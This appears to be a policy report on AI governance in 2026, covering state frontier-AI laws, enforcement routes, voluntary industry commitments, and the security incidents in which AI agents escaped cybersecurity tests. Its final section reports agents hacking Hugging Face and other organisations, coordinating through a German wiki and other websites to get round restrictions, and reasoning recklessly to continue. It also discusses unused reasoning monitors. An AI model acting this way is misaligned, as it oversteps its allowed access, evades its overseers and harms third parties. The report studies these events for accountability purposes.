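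The administration had more success in Colorado. The order named only one state law, Colorado's law against discrimination by AI tools in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI had sued to block it, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April 2026. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

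A judge paused the Colorado law after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to put the case on hold because they thought legislators might replace the law. By July the state had repealed it, although a new federal proposal against state AI laws still singled it out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The administration got the result it wanted without a court ruling on its argument. But the lawsuit may only have hastened the repeal, since legislators had already postponed the law once in 2025.

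xAI has done worse elsewhere. A federal court refused to block California's law on training-data summaries, and xAI appealed. In July 2026 the company challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The court denied an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

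None of these cases tested a frontier safety law. A challenger could argue that California burdens companies in other states, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that kind of argument in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms. A free speech challenge may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Frontier developers could argue that a report on catastrophic risk likewise forces them to take a position on a disputed subject. That argument seems weaker for test results and incident reports, which are mostly factual.

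The federal government may have an easier way to limit California's SB 53 than going to court. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so an agency could in principle excuse a contractor from part of it through the contract's terms.

### Deceptive promises

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against AI companies that deceive consumers. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A false claim about the privacy of chatbot conversations would easily meet this test. A broken promise to test for biological weapons risks is a harder case, because the company could argue that hardly anyone chose its chatbot because of that promise. The FTC would have a stronger case if a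 bank had bought the model partly for its safety record.

The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It typically obtains an order that sets out what the company must do, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. An order against an AI company could turn a vague safety promise into precise duties, often lasting 20 years.

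In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that a company broke the law. But the probe shows that an administration opposed to new AI rules will still use existing consumer protection law to investigate AI companies.

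The state laws require large developers to publish a framework, which gives the FTC more to enforce against companies that would otherwise promise little. Any false statement in that framework could draw scrutiny from the FTC as well as the state.

State attorneys general can also enforce their own consumer protection laws, including in states with no frontier AI law. Florida's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled subscribers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, far more than the fines in SB 53. But courts have a lot of discretion in counting violations, and a real penalty would probably be much smaller. In 2024, Texas's attorney general used this kind of law against Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low error rate for its medical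 AI. The settlement required clearer disclosures but no payment.

### Private lawsuits and shareholders

The New York and Illinois laws expressly deny private citizens a right to sue over violations, but they preserve other legal rights, so an injured person can still bring a claim for negligence or a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and, at that early stage, rejected the company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected as free speech.

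A published safety framework could help such a plaintiff prove negligence, which requires showing that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have. If the company promised a test in its framework, that promise is evidence that it considered the test reasonable, although a jury could still disagree. The plaintiff would also have to show that the missing test caused her injury. That could be difficult if a criminal used the model, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves developers free to argue that somebody else was responsible.

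Lawsuits also work poorly for the largest disasters. A company can't pay for damage beyond its assets and insurance, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

The federal government sometimes sides with the company being sued. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the executive branch, not private groups, has ultimate responsibility for enforcing federal law (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). The department could not easily use that argument against a negligence claim, which rests on state law.

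Shareholders may have more influence than injured users once a company goes public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and was soon worth more than $2 trillion, as Daly and Condon reported. Public companies must disclose their main risks, and federal securities law bans them from misleading investors about important facts. If SpaceX told investors that xAI tested every model for dangerous capabilities, and a leak revealed that xAI had skipped the tests, SpaceX's shares could fall, and a 1% fall would erase about $20 billion in value. Investors who had bought at the inflated price could sue together for their losses if they could show that the company had misled them knowingly or recklessly.

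Fraud law also protects investors in private companies, but these class actions are much easier when shares trade publicly, because courts generally presume that buyers relied on the market price. Even then, vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" are rarely enough for a claim. SpaceX could also argue that, because xAI is only one part of its business, a skipped test was too minor to matter to investors. Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, so investors may have no claim if a dangerous model raises the share price.

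### European rules for American companies

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

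The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself, tell a company to restrict or recall it in Europe, and fine the company if it refuses. No American state has such a power over frontier models.

An American company could avoid these duties by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would give up a very large market. Most developers sell much the same model everywhere, so they also learn something about the model Americans use from the tests they run for Europe. The public may learn less, because much of the documentation goes to the Commission in confidence.

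The Commission might also hesitate to use its powers. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies, and a recall of a leading American model would surely provoke him. Smith and two colleagues think the midterm elections could bring the United States and Europe closer on AI, but Trump will control trade policy until January 2029.

### The Super Intelligence Force

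Trump announced a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent will be members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group, like an executive order, gives the government no new powers over private companies.

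The group could still affect companies through powers that agencies already have. Intelligence agencies can warn developers about attempts to steal their models, and the government can require tests in its contracts. A company that wants federal business would have a strong reason to agree to the tests, although it could turn down the contract.

### How far these laws restrain a company

The state fines are tiny relative to the revenue of the largest AI companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and 0.02% for one with $5 billion in revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. The maximum European fine for the $5 billion company would be $150 million. To reach that sum, New York would need to prove 51 violations and California would need to prove 150.

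A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in almost $14 million a day. If skipping a promised month of tests let it release a popular model sooner, it could easily earn more than the fine. But a state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and produce evidence that the FTC, injured users or shareholders could use. These may deter a company that depends on large customers or is about to sell shares much more than the fine would.

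The state laws also do little to restrain a company that describes its risks honestly. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. It does forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar rule. Its SB 315 is also a testing law in a limited sense, because it requires audits, but an auditor who thought a model was dangerous could not stop its release.

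Congress could also remove these duties, as the House draft of June 2026 would have done for three years. SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that preempts it. Preemption bills often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI thinks a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, because it singles out AI companies. The exemption would probably protect negligence and consumer protection law, which apply to every industry. Illinois's audit requirement, the strictest state duty, doesn't take effect until 2028, so a preemption law passed in 2027 could cancel it before any company had been audited.

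## What have the leading AI companies promised, and have they kept their word?

State laws can hold a company to its own safety framework, so their value depends on what the company is willing to promise. The largest developers had made several sets of promises before any of those laws took effect. They have mostly kept their promises to publish documents, though sometimes late. They have done worse on promises that could delay a launch or use scarce computing power, and outsiders can't check whether they have kept some of the most important ones.

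### Washington in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

In July 2023, President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities with help from outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on significant new models, study AI's risks to society and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

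Most of these promises had no deadline or measurable standard. A company could say it had used outside testers whether it hired two biologists for three days or fifty for three months. The promises about particular models also covered only models more powerful than the best ones then on the market. But the companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so they did not end when Biden left office or when Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

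Sixteen companies made a stronger promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The group included xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, neither of which had joined the Washington commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below those thresholds.

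Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments included a promise to stop, but each company could choose its own thresholds, and a company that sets a threshold high enough may never reach it.

### From a capability test to a safeguard

A safety framework is essentially a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, the company must have specific safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company revised in April 2025, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

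In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or automate the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. OpenAI applied this rule in February 2026 to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its testers had the model try to solve hacking puzzles, exploit known flaws in web applications and attack simulated networks. The results did not prove that the model had reached High, but OpenAI could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

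That decision triggered the safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use for signs of an attack and sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model. Security professionals could get fuller access by verifying their identity. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

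The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required against a model deceiving or working against its own developer. The group argued that this requirement applied to any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The Midas Project also alleged that the release violated California's SB 53, which OpenAI denied.

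Whoever was right, the problem is that OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and interpreted the rule when its meaning was disputed. Its interpretation may have been sincere, but it also allowed OpenAI to go ahead with the release, and a regulator or court would at least not have had a commercial interest in doing so.

The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This makes some sense, because one company's restraint protects fewer people when a similar model is already available elsewhere. But if several companies adopt the same exception, the least careful one can give all the others grounds to relax their requirements.

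### Testing by the government

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not give the government the power to delay a launch.

The companies have kept at least part of this promise. American and British government testers published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

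Companies have an interest in cooperating like this, since they get free testing from people who may know things they don't. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* pointed out that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons that no private company can match. It described the White House commitments and the partnerships with CAISI as existing building blocks for federal rules. The main test of the agreements would come if officials found a serious danger days before a launch and the company wanted to go ahead anyway.

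The Trump administration then worked out a broader arrangement. On 4 August 2026, the White House met companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a framework under which the government would review frontier models before launch. Officials did not plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

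The secrecy drew objections from smaller developers and advocacy groups. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Smaller companies can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, while their larger rivals took part in the discussions. In September, a coalition asked Trump to release the framework, which supports his 2 June executive order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) welcomed the administration's work on AI safety but argued that the process for reviewing models had to be public.

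The government has good reason to keep some of this confidential, because publishing test questions on biological weapons would be dangerous and would help companies train their models to pass. That doesn't justify hiding which companies take part, how long a review lasts or what happens when a model fails. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell what a company agreed to do or whether it has done it.

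### The White House Accord

The White House Accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page of text and a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

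It describes four layers of controls and audits, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
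- **An internal review team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the same controls are working as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

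Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described these layers as a mandate, but the signatories wrote that companies "should" establish them. They made a firmer promise in the closing lines, where they wrote that each of their companies was "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it, but they set no date for keeping it. They also wrote that it might make sense over time to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

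The accord has no penalty and does not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or name. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it sets no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. It does add an outside audit and a board committee, which neither earlier joint commitment required. The companies have therefore promised more supervision than before, though less of it in public.

| Promise | Companies | Main promise | What companies agreed to publish |
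|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect weights and report on capabilities | A report on each significant new model |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Set risk thresholds, and hold back a model that safeguards can't keep below them | A safety framework by February 2025 |
| CAISI agreements, from August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Give government testers access before and after release | No general duty |
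| Voluntary framework, August 2026 | Several, including the largest developers | Government review before launch | Terms are confidential |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, internal review, outside audit and a board committee | Nothing |

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in the Brookings Institution article *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text supports him. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company tests whether a model will help with chemical weapons by asking it ten simple questions, an auditor could truthfully report that the test works as intended.

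David Sacks defended the accord on X, crediting the president with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks has a point, because a chief executive who has personally signed a promise of outside audits will be embarrassed if caught without an auditor. But someone has to find out first, and the accord makes that harder than it needed to be.

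Two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, described the Joint Commitment modestly, as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considered it a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered, a notable reservation from a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute.

The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but also told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they were so complex. If he is right, the outside audits he had just endorsed will be hard to do well.

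Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. When Trump listed the agencies that would catch people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive promises.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's, Amodei (2026) wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Trahan's revised bill would require a similar arrangement. The evaluators could find more than a yearly auditor would, but Anthropic had independently promised to use them, so we can't give the accord much credit.

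The other signatories may also be hiring auditors and setting up committees. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and security before it signed. The accord has no deadline, so a company that had done nothing by December would not have broken its word.

### Scoring the promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments of 2023 into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. A company got credit for a criterion only if the researchers found public evidence that the company had met it.

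The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged about 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. The later group scored lower partly because it included companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, which are not mainly developers of frontier models and had less to report.

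The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They also did poorly on encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws. Weight security matters because a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards. Some of the companies that scored zero probably neglected security, while others probably chose not to describe theirs because doing so could help an attacker. We can't tell from the study which companies did which.

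The same difficulty affects the overall scores. The 53% average means that outsiders could confirm about half of what the researchers looked for, not that companies kept about half their promises. Suppose one company keeps nine of ten promises but publishes evidence for only five, while another keeps six but publishes convincing claims about eight. A scorer relying on public documents would give the first company 50% and the second 80%, even though the first kept more.

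OpenAI's case shows that a company can score well, and honestly publish more than its rivals, while ignoring safety warnings from its own staff. According to Basu, a *New York Times* report on the day of the accord revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reporters relied on company emails, according to Duball. No one could have found those warnings in a system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model.

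Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored only 52%. The study did not measure whether the companies followed their frameworks, so a company that promised little could score badly even if it kept every promise.

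The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which combines both questions. A panel of experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities.

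These grades are more subjective than Wang's scores, and the institute has a position on the outcome. But in both studies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do more than most of their competitors, though they also leave large gaps.

Researchers may soon have less public evidence for judging whether companies keep their promises. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The index's researchers changed some of the questions, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they also concluded that companies had become less open. If companies publish less, scores based on public evidence will fall even when behaviour stays the same. An audit with access to internal records could distinguish worse behaviour from reduced disclosure, which is a good reason to make the accord's outside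 audits public.

### Late, redefined and withdrawn promises

Individual cases show that companies have seldom broken a promise openly. More often, they have kept one late, decided that it didn't apply, or changed it.

xAI was late with its safety framework. It published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. The deadline passed in May without an explanation, and the final version appeared in August. In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4, then its most powerful model, without a safety report. Mistral, a French company that had also signed in Seoul, published no framework by the February deadline.

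Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a short safety report. The company said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. If "experimental" releases don't count as launches, a company can give millions of people access to a model while saying it hasn't launched it.

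OpenAI used a similar argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. That was defensible, because OpenAI was already selling more capable models. But OpenAI also decides which of its models are at the frontier, so it could easily widen the exception.

OpenAI also failed to keep a promise about computing power. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. The company said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Computing power used for safety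 research can't be used to train the next product, so this promise was much harder to keep than a promise to publish a report.

Anthropic has disclosed some of its own lapses. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of required tests three days late, and judged that the delay had posed little risk. Outsiders would almost certainly never have noticed. Under a scoring system that marks companies down for every known lapse, Anthropic would score worse than a company that kept a similar delay quiet.

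In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed its commitments to the Biden White House from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section to make that clear. If no one had raised the removal, the public might reasonably have concluded that the commitments had lapsed, because the companies had never said how they would announce that they were ending one.

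The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its unconditional promise, made in 2023, not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. It did so mainly because competitors were continuing without a similar promise. Anthropic now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, such as when it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks from its models.

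Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it, which is better than quietly ignoring the old rule. But a promise to stop matters most when competition makes stopping hard, and Anthropic changed its promise under that pressure.

Companies have reasons to keep promises that no one can enforce. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few candidates did this. But recruits and customers can only reward what they see, so this pressure works better for a published framework than for the security of model weights or the computing budget of a safety team.

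## What did the security incidents of 2026 show about self-governance?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went beyond their practice targets in cybersecurity tests and entered systems belonging to other organisations. In such a test, a model tries to break into a practice target inside a closed environment. Testers often switch off the safeguards that customers' models run with, to see everything the model can do. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities partly because their own safety frameworks require it. No AI law specified how to contain these tests, so the companies' conduct is good evidence of how self-governance works under strain.

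| Case | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July, after early signs in May | 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI, government websites | Reportedly June | During a later review | 25 September |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September |

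### Who noticed?

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The agents broke into its systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July the company realised that its own models were responsible for the intrusion.

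The attack was large enough that someone should have seen it sooner. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to stop it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know how far the problem went. Their staff closed the gaps they had found and restarted the tests, and agents were back online within days.

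Anthropic began reviewing old test runs on 23 July, only after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day when it found signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had identified three cases by the next day. One model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and another had published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

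That first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic did not find that case until August, while gathering records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI's models had to break through barriers to get out, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that the company and its testing partner had left open by mistake. Anthropic's models look less dangerous, but the company's supervision looks worse, because a careful check of the connection would probably have prevented all four cases.

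Much less is public about Meta and Google. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported their cases in August and September. 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that both companies have disclosed that their systems attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge. All four companies therefore seem to have detected the problem late, so carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

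### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to a *New York Times* report of 29 September, carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In a longer extract in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

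OpenAI's own investigation largely supports the employees. The company had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI has improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. Still, the employees had identified the right weakness, and executives turned them down to protect a release schedule, as critics of self-governance would predict.

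A company spokesman told the *Times* that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. The emails did reach top executives, so they knew about the concerns. Outside researchers had a similar experience when they reported flaws that exposed staff messages, source code and customers' chats. They said OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first.

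AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people who said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. The older complaints make it harder to dismiss the two emails as an isolated lapse, although a hidden recorder has little to do with containing a model.

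Anthropic's July report mentions no earlier warnings from staff. That is weak evidence that there were none, because OpenAI's summary of its own incident also omits the emails, which the public learned about from journalists. There appears to be no comparable account from inside Meta or Google.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents fairly quickly once they knew what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection. Anthropic notified its testing partner and the affected organisations three days after identifying the first cases, and the public three days after that. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would hardly have made either company faster, and it would not have shortened the weeks or months before discovery. The deadline probably wouldn't have applied to these incidents anyway. Tyler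 Johnston of the Midas Project also pointed out this gap in the state laws to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's disclosure was more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet.

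However, Anthropic's first explanation was too lenient on its models. In July, the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after further analysis suggested that the models had been reckless and had favoured evidence that let them carry on. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but for more than a month the public had only the milder version.

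OpenAI was less forthcoming about what else its agents had done. Some of them had used a German wiki to exchange messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack promptly because it considered the attack a security incident, but it treated the wiki case as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already described. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then reported that the agents had used more than ten other websites in the same way. This activity did not amount to hacking, so it was fair to consider it less urgent. But what outsiders learned depended on how OpenAI chose to classify the activity, much as it had depended on Google's "experimental" label when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

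On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and with Census Bureau data. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reported that OpenAI found the agents had read only public information and changed nothing. The BBC, quoted in lamplighter's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), dated the incidents to June.

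On the same day, the AI research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The department found no sign that the attempt had any effect. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). OpenAI said it was reviewing these findings.

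Both companies let in independent investigators on terms the companies had agreed to. Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the missed signs in May or the warnings from staff. Those matter more for judging the company than anything the agents wrote to each other. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that the company had reportedly restricted independent auditing.

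Anthropic offered METR better terms. METR would have at least eight weeks and could see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it.

### The pause and the shelved model

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no start or end date, but the company had told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller ones continued. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests in July but did not similarly pause training, because it considered its safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *OpenAI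 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

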